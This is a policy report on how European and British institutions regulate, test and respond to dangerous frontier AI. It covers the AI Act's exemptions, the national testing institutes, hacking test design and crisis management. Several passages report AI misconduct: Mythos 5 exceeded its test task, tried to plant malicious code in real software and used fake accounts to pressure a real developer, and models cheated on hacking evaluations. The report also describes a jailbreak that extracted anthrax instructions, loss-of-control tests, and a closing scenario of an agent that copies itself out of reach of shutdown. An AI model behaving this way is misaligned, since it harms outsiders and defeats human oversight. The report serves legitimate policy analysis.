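A model with both civilian and intelligence customers is a good test of the Act's national security exclusion. Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model to a hospital in Lyon and to a French intelligence service. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records, and the intelligence service uses it to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks.

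Article 55 applies to the company because it has placed the model on the EU market. The company must test the model for hacking ability and protect the weights, and the Commission can inspect its work. The hospital's system also falls under the Act, although the exact rules depend on what the system does.

The intelligence service's use is exempt. Under Recital 24, as reproduced by DATUREX, a system that a company first sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, even if it is unmodified. The service could remove the model's safeguards and train it to write better attack software, and the AI Office would have no right to examine the result. If that version escaped or a foreign spy stole it, it could do more damage than the hospital's version could.

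A company might also build a model only for armed forces and intelligence services. The exclusion covers "AI systems" and does not mention general-purpose models, so lawyers could argue over whether Article 55 still applied to such a model. A government would probably insist that it did not, and the treaty's sentence on national security would support that position.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. Article 3 lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence from the convention. States' human rights obligations still apply and could restrain a security service that used AI to spy on journalists, but they would hardly require the service to check whether its hacking model could escape.

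### A model that never leaves the laboratory

Now suppose the company trains a stronger model and uses it only inside its laboratory in California. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research models not yet on the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research on them, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On a plain reading, the company could let the model escape from a test and hack into a Belgian bank without breaching Article 55.

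The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires companies to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Under the Code, companies also promise to assess risks before they release a model.

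The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts had reached no clear consensus. The Act is a product law that focuses on when a company puts something on the market, so it is not well suited to accidents that happen earlier. According to Constantin, some lawyers go further and think the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the company later sells, since the company can hardly assess the risks of developing the model once it has been developed. The reading is much weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell. Recital 97 indicates that a model does not count as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that designs the company's next commercial product might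 be "essential", but no court has decided the question.

This gap matters for catastrophic risk because the most dangerous model at any given time may be one that its developer has not released, particularly if the developer uses it to automate AI research. The Council of Europe's convention deals with the problem more directly, because its research exemption does not apply when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the convention places obligations on states and gives no inspector access to a company's models.

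### How much protection does the Act give?

The Star calls the Act's rules on dangerous uses of AI the most far-reaching in the world. That is a fair description of the rules for the most capable models, because the duties are binding, the Commission explicitly includes loss of control among the risks that companies must address, and inspectors can demand the same access as a company's own staff. Benifei argues that the AI Office already has the powers it needs and lacks only political backing, money and technical experts.

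The Act can also protect people outside Europe. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a company that removes dangerous biological knowledge to satisfy the AI Office will probably remove it for customers in Brazil and Japan too. This protection is strongest against the misuse of commercial models, such as terrorists asking a chatbot for help with a virus. It would be weaker if companies released models elsewhere first and brought them to Europe months later.

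But withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop people elsewhere from using it. If the AI Office made a company withdraw a model that was good at designing viruses, a terrorist in another country could still use it to design one that spread to Europe. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve even less, because nobody can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. A Chinese developer with no office, staff or bank account in the EU could also ignore a fine.

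Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees another weakness in that a company facing restrictions can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and switched to a different one. He told Soares that regulators should ask which powers would prevent the next incident, and suggested that they might require companies to keep models off the internet until the safety problems were solved. This would address the summer's break-ins more directly than a recall, since the company would have to change how it runs the model.

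Even that remedy would be hard to impose on an unreleased model abroad. The AI Office could ask the Californian company how it contains the model and threaten to restrict sales of its other products in Europe. The threat might work on a company with many European customers, but it would be less effective if the American government told the company not to cooperate. Washington showed in June 2026 that it was willing to cut Europeans off from advanced models itself. If the company refused, only American authorities could legally enter the laboratory, disconnect the model or stop the next training run.

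## How do European governments find out what the strongest models can do?

AI companies test their own models before release and decide how much of the results to publish. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's testing institute when he was prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the EU now have bodies whose job includes testing advanced models, but only the EU's has a legal right to access them.

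### Four testing bodies compared

| Body | Place in government | Money | Staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Cabinet Office | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| INESIA, France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Not stated separately | Drawn from existing public bodies | None of its own |
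| DE-AISI, Germany | Digital and interior ministries | Not settled by August 2026 | Drawn from two existing agencies | None |
| AI Office, EU | European Commission | €46 million at the start, for the whole office | 36 in the evaluation unit in August 2026 | Can demand access; the Commission can impose fines |

AISI tests models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and funds outside research on AI safety. It also has priority access to public supercomputers. The extra £120 million came in the autumn budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a British official but far below what AI companies pay.

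The institute was part of the science department until July 2026, when the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. It does not answer to a security ministry, though it works with the intelligence agencies and one former director came from GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

The French institute, INESIA, is closest to the security services. The government announced it in February 2025, according to ActuIA. It is a network of existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads it jointly with part of the economy ministry. France's Sénat puts the secretariat's 2026 budget at €318 million, but that also pays for cybersecurity and other services, so it gives little idea of what INESIA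 spends.

On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. Germans had been debating whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, against the country's financial system (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted a body like Britain's that could test such systems quickly, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

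Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute is so far mostly a joint project of the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which handles other safety questions. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it had no permanent legal form in August and that outside proposals for its budget ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asks in *AI Security Institute* (2026) for an exemption from the rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than ministries do.

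The EU's AI Office has the most legal power but some of the worst hiring rules. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, criticises its rigid pay scales, months-long recruitment and preference for balancing nationalities. Companies are also reluctant to give the office access to their models because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

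Pralle and colleagues expect the same problem in Germany, where the Federal Network Agency also enforces the AI Act. A developer might fear that anything it told the testers would reach the Commission's investigators. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with its parent agencies. That might well persuade companies to cooperate, but if German testers found that a particular model could plan an attack on a power grid, they would be withholding the details from the officials best able to respond.

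### How a hacking test works

AISI's test of Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, is a good example because the institute published the design and the numbers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes what it did in April 2026:

1. The testers turned a threat into a task with a clear end point. They built a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", which an attacker takes over in 32 steps.
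2. They set a human baseline. They estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish.
3. They gave the model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
4. They ran the test ten times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.
5. They counted. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

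AISI also sets shorter puzzles that test one skill at a time. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times in ten. In May a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. A second simulation, of an industrial control system, provided better evidence of progress. The newer version was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

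A success rate of 30 per cent may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the failures. Failures are more likely to go unnoticed at a small firm than at a bank with a security team.

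The result also depends on how much the testers spend. Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. In July AISI warned that low-budget tests can lead governments to underestimate a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A wealthy state trying to break into a ministry can afford far more attempts than a testing institute.

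### Why biology is harder to test

Testers measure how well a model does parts of the work of making a pandemic virus, such as answering expert questions, designing DNA on a computer or helping a beginner in a laboratory. They test the parts because they cannot ask a model to make a real virus and count how often it succeeds.

AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, covered two years of tests in biology, chemistry and hacking, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report found that AI systems outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge. It also found that they were "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" that had been out of reach, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. The second finding is more worrying, because the need for practical laboratory skill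 is partly what has kept beginners from making weapons.

In May 2026 The New York Times watched AISI test a chatbot's safeguards. Four experts asked it how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a program to send it thousands of questions until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. This showed that a skilled team could get past the safeguards, but not that a beginner could, or that the instructions would have worked.

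In October AISI examined protein-design AI models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found that this removed the dangerous ability without much damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training might bring it back, which matters most for open-weight models.

The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and agencies. Secrecy is sensible for biology, where a full account of a successful test could help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders less able to check the institute's biology results than its hacking results.

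SecureBio, an American non-profit, has been more open about its method. Its paper *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with biologists who have PhDs and at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years in coding. In one task, the agent writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, and software then checks whether the program runs and uses the right quantities. The best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures. The models had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity, which suggests they currently help more with following known methods than with inventing new ones.

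### What the companies share

AISI gets most of its pre-release access to models through voluntary agreements. To find out the most a model can do, it may also need a version with some safeguards removed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI disabled some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections for its hacking tests in July 2026. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same, so the results are relevant to more than the version customers use.

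It is less clear how much the testers learn about how companies build their models. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. The details matter because a model trained on puzzles similar to those in the tests may score well without being much better at real attacks.

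When AISI finds weaknesses in a model, it often tells the company so that the company can fix them. For example, its researchers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI also publishes some results. Its findings on Mythos Preview came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. But no law requires a company to let AISI test its models or publish the results.

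The government does not always reveal which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models as Google had given it to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public therefore cannot tell whether the company refused a test, the model passed or the results were too alarming to publish.

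### When a company holds a model back

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. By September, it was having trouble getting newer models.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI. Comparable American organisations did get it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no public reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but did not have the newer version either.

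Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American officials had finished their own checks. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

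AISI could do nothing about this legally, so British ministers lobbied Washington. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

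In the British government's defence, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period, so the refusals were not a complete ban. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, was more critical, saying that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could do that for models sold in Britain, but it might not help if the American government forbade a company to comply. The company would then have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain.

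### Should the institutes secure models for governments to use?

Grimm wants the institutes to help European governments use American models as well as test them. He notes that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, uses Mythos for cyberattacks, and that there is no public record of a European military or security agency using frontier AI in operations. He also argues that rules requiring governments to buy European would leave them with worse tools. By his account, a mid-sized model from Mistral performs worse than one of OpenAI's smallest and costs fourteen times as much.

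Grimm thinks the institutes should negotiate access because they already deal with the companies and understand the models. Each government would run the best American models on its own computers, cut off from the internet. He compares this with Trident, the nuclear missile system that Britain controls but that needs American maintenance.

Days after he made this proposal, the American government's June cut-off showed what could go wrong. The commerce secretary's order covered every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The University of Surrey explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

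Critics of dependence draw different lessons from this. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), from the German industry group KI Bundesverband, calls for a national institute but also for Europe to build its own AI for detecting and stopping cyberattacks. The University of Surrey recommends replacing commercial contracts with access guarantees between governments. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

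The critics are right that relying on access for use is riskier than relying on access for testing. If AISI loses access to a model, the government knows less about a danger, but if a cyber-defence agency loses the model that monitors its networks, those networks may be exposed the same day. Grimm's offline computers would reduce that risk, since Washington could not switch them off remotely, but the models on them would soon be out of date. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a closed model that received no updates would be no better at hacking than the best open-weight models within about half a year.

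Europeans have no such alternative for testing, because they can learn what the American models do only by testing those models. It would therefore make sense to keep testing separate from buying. An institute that also had to negotiate its government's supply of models would have a reason not to publish an embarrassing result. The companies whose models are tested are already donors too. In October OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of free model use to Britain's new biosecurity programme, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

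### What a test can establish about catastrophe

Success in a well-designed test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have spent too little or used the wrong tools. Mythos Preview failed the industrial simulation in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the test did not measure what it could do with the industrial ones.

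Good behaviour is even harder to prove. If a model behaves safely in 300 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01. If companies then gave it a million tasks a day, it might misbehave 10,000 times a day. That would be a nuisance for most products, but a system capable of irreversible damage might cause it with a single failure.

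Test conditions can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks in April had no defenders and did not penalise Mythos Preview for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would get into a well-protected system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. In July AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect an ability to find loopholes in the test.

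A more basic difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. During a hacking test that July, Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to plant malicious code in real software. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test put outsiders at risk.

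In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They concluded that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

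Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. According to Nexairi Mentis, an AISI study from April had found that the models it tested could not reliably tell its scenarios from real use. This is somewhat reassuring about the older models, but more capable ones may be better at telling the difference.

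AISI has built loss-of-control tests of whether an agent can copy itself and whether it can break out of the closed environment in which it runs. These tests measure ability, so a model that fails both is probably not about to escape. They don't show whether a model that passes would try, and no current test can reliably predict what it would do with real access and months of freedom.

At the end of November the institute's directors set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

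## How would Europe cope with an AI-driven attack or a system out of control?

Nobody can prove that current safety methods will work on more powerful models, so governments also need to plan for those methods failing. Governments got some practice in 2026, when AI found software flaws faster than people could repair them, AI agents broke into real organisations during tests, and researchers discovered weaknesses in encryption that people rely on today.

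### What happened in 2026

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could use. By early June it had found more than 10,000 serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their systems before attackers got a similar model.

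The EU took five months to get the model for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA:

- In April the EU began to ask for access. Anthropic said the model could do great harm if someone misused it, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. It also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes.
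- In late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate. On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.
- On 12 June the American government cut off foreign users. ENISA lost out, while the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept an early version, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.
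- On 30 June Washington lifted the order, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.
- On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use it only for defence.

OpenAI gave ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before Anthropic granted access to Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

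The delay probably did less harm than the diplomatic quarrel suggests. When an American company repairs a flaw in its operating system, a hospital in Lisbon gets the repair too. The risk was greater for software that few Americans use, such as a control program written for German water companies, because the organisations with early access had little reason to check it.

In the same months, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems during tests, though people could still stop them. The Commission learned of one break-in, at the AI platform Hugging Face, from a company blog post. In a faster-moving emergency, officials might lose the hours when they could do the most good.

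Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects bank transfers, medical records and diplomatic messages. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they would withhold the details.

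The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security".

The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Post-quantum encryption is meant to resist quantum computers, future machines that could break many of today's codes. Martin said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses it. Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". The NSA, by contrast, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move immediately.

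The NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but no EU country does. A similar warning might therefore reach Berlin or Brussels later than London.

On 3 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Four weeks later, two AI models completed the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC then advised organisations to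 connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Attacks on infrastructure are already common. The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were involved in about 75 per cent of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

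### The Commission's action plan, measure by measure

The European Commission set out its response on 7 July 2026 in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which contains nine key actions, none with its own budget.

| Measure | Due | New or old? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including their hacking abilities | 2027 | New | The Commission plans a call for bids but gives no sum |
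| Blueprint for access to AI with advanced cyber abilities | End of 2026 | New, but only guidance | Not stated |
| Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | End of 2026 | Partly new; may build on an existing platform | Participants cover their own costs |
| Advice from ENISA on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026 | Extends ENISA's normal work | Not stated |
| Better handling of reported software flaws | From the third quarter of 2026 | Updates systems that exist under older laws | Not stated |
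| Pilot campaign to repair open-source software | End of 2026 | New pilot under a strategy from June 2026 | Voluntary sponsors |
| "Grand Challenge" to build AI that helps repair flaws | End of 2026 | New | No sum given |
| Computing time for cyber defence at EU-backed AI centres | No date | Uses existing centres | Not stated |
| Training for cybersecurity staff | End of 2026 | New courses in an existing academy | Not stated |

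The plan mentions money, but most of it was already due to be spent. The EU is spending €200 million on AI and cybersecurity from research and digital programmes that run until the end of 2027. Another €100 million is for defence technology start-ups, and only part of it will go to cyber and AI companies.

Much of the rest of the plan restates older laws. The most important is the NIS2 Directive, which sets security rules for 18 critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Commission urges governments to write it into national law "as a matter of urgency", although the deadline was October 2024. Others include the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial companies. Repeating these laws is still useful, because an organisation that installs security updates promptly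 is harder to hack whether or not the hacker uses AI.

The evaluation capacity would fill a gap, because most leading third-party organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, according to the European Commission. A European tester could warn officials early about dangerous abilities in hacking or biology, and its reports would reach the AI Office. But it would not certify models, and it will not exist before 2027.

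The access blueprint responds directly to the dispute over Mythos. It will set criteria for which public bodies, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers should get powerful models, and how they should keep them safe. It should also include emergency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The blueprint places no new duties on companies, so it could not have prevented the American order in June, though at best it would have meant that a power company already knew which weaker model to switch to.

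The repair measures may matter more in the long run. The Commission admits that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. Suppose a power company learns of 40 flaws a month and can repair 30. After a year it has a backlog of 120. If AI doubles the number of discoveries to 80 a month while the company still repairs 30, the backlog after a year is 600, five times as large.

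A backlog in shared software can affect many companies at once. The Commission cites an industry report that found open-source code in 98 per cent of software projects. In critical infrastructure sectors, about 80 per cent of projects had at least one high-risk or critical flaw. Volunteers maintain some of this code in their spare time. Under the pilot campaign, a government or company could lend them staff or AI tools.

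The Commission's plan treats AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, and does not discuss an AI system that people cannot control. The evaluators might notice a model's tendency to escape, but none of the nine actions covers what officials should do after a model escapes.

### Critics and the Commission's case

In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. Critics saw a familiar EU habit of producing paperwork. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe depended on others more for the infrastructure that runs the models than for the models themselves.

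*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, made a different criticism three weeks before the plan came out. It argued that the EU already had most of the laws it needed but could not enforce them on models that anyone can download. In January 2025, Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still get the model's weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere. CEPS recommended placing legal duties on such platforms and giving the AI Office its own staff to test models' hacking abilities. Duties on platforms would slow the spread of a dangerous model, but determined users would still find copies on file-sharing networks.

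The European Commission bases its case on speed. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that advanced models could build hacking tools "in minutes or hours" at a fraction of the cost of human experts. The Commission calls the plan an "initial and targeted response" and says existing laws are robust if governments apply them properly. It also says that companies use unclear criteria to decide who gets early access, and that the blueprint should help fix this.

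This defence is reasonable for ordinary cybersecurity, because guidance and shared testing can start within months, while new laws would take years. The defence is weaker on dependence, because a company can ignore guidance and the US government can override the company.

ENISA's assessment is mixed. In November 2026 it gave member states an average of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity maturity, capabilities and resources, and found that capacity had improved, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). An average can hide a weak country, and because electricity grids cross borders, an attack there could also affect its neighbours.

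### Who manages a crisis?

In an emergency, the EU mostly helps national governments share information and lend each other equipment. The Commission and the High Representative set out their approach to every kind of crisis, from floods to war, in the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025. They want households to be able to manage on their own for at least 72 hours, and they promised a crisis hub in the Commission to bring warnings together, but the strategy gives nobody new powers of command.

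Officials could use several arrangements if AI caused a major disruption:

- The Integrated Political Crisis Response brings national governments and EU institutions to one table. The country that holds the Council presidency usually activates it, as happened during the Covid-19 pandemic.
- The Civil Protection Mechanism handles practical help. A government asks for equipment such as generators, and others offer it through a centre in Brussels that works around the clock. The EU also has a reserve of its own.
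- The cyber-crisis plan, which the Council adopted in June 2025, divides work into three levels. National response teams exchange technical information, a network of senior officials called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response, and ministers take political decisions. The plan is not binding.
- The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private companies that governments can call in to help with a large attack.

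Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires EU countries to help one another after a terrorist attack or disaster. Each government chooses what help to send.

Britain has a shorter chain of command. The NCSC leads the defence against cyberattacks, and the highest level on its severity scale is a "national cyber emergency", according to POST, which briefs Parliament on science. The NCSC identified 429 incidents in its 2025 review, of which 204 were in the top three categories. In a serious crisis, ministers meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee.

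British ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an event threatens serious damage, for example by cutting off energy supplies. They could use these regulations to seize property or ban an activity, which might include running a particular AI system in a British data centre. The regulations last for at most 30 days, and lapse earlier if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

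This makes Britain faster than the EU at deciding what to do at home. But ministers in London cannot shut down a server in Frankfurt, and since Brexit Britain has not been part of EU-CyCLONe or the Civil Protection Mechanism. Britain also has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

### A blackout in three countries

Suppose an American company sells access to a capable AI agent. A criminal group opens an account and uses the agent to disrupt the computer systems of electricity companies in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Three million homes lose power at 6 p.m. on a Monday. The AI company can still switch off the model behind the agent.

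Engineers start repairs at once and do not need to know who is responsible. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, from causes unrelated to AI, grid operators restored almost all supplies by the next morning, months before investigators published their findings. Recovery from an attack could take longer if it destroyed equipment or if the attackers were still inside the network.

Several organisations would have to report the incident, each under different rules:

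| Who reports? | To whom? | Under which rule? | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies | National cyber response team or regulator | NIS2 Directive | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours, then a final report a month later |
| National electricity authorities | Neighbouring countries and the Commission | 2019 regulation on electricity crises | "Without undue delay" after declaring a crisis | Within three months of the end of the crisis |
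| Makers of the flawed software | National response team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw | Within 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available |
| The AI company | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| The AI company, if it signed the Code of Practice | The same | Code of Practice | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks, then within 60 days of the end |

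Under the Code, a company has two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company might argue that a blackout that ended on Tuesday morning was not irreversible, and that the five-day limit applied instead.

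The company's deadline also starts only when it learns that its model was involved. If investigators take a week to trace the attack to the model and tell the company, a two-day deadline expires nine days after the blackout and a five-day deadline expires after twelve. A company that monitors its customers well might find out sooner, so careless monitoring gives a company more time.

The company itself is the quickest to stop the attack, because it can close the group's account in minutes. Other authorities have narrower powers:

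- National regulators can order an electricity company to secure or disconnect its own systems. They have no such power over the AI company.
- Police and courts can seize servers in their own country. If the model runs in Virginia, they need American help.
- The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act, but even its urgent procedure is a tool for regulating sales and was not built to stop an attack within hours.
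- The American government could put pressure on the company or order it to act, as it did with Anthropic in June.

ENISA and the EU's crisis networks cannot order anyone to shut anything down. If Germany wanted an AI model switched off everywhere and the Netherlands objected because its hospitals used it, no EU official could settle the dispute immediately. Electricity companies would report the incident to national cyber teams, while the AI company would report to the AI Office. Neither set of reporting rules makes any official responsible for combining the reports.

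Despite these gaps, Europe would probably cope. The company has strong commercial reasons to cooperate, and engineers know how to restart a grid. But if the criminals had used a downloaded open-weight model, there would be no account to close, and police would have to find the group and its computers.

### The same blackout after the developer loses control

In a variant of this scenario, the same three countries lose power, but no criminals are involved. The agent has copied itself from the company's computers onto rented servers in several countries, and the company can neither direct it nor switch it off.

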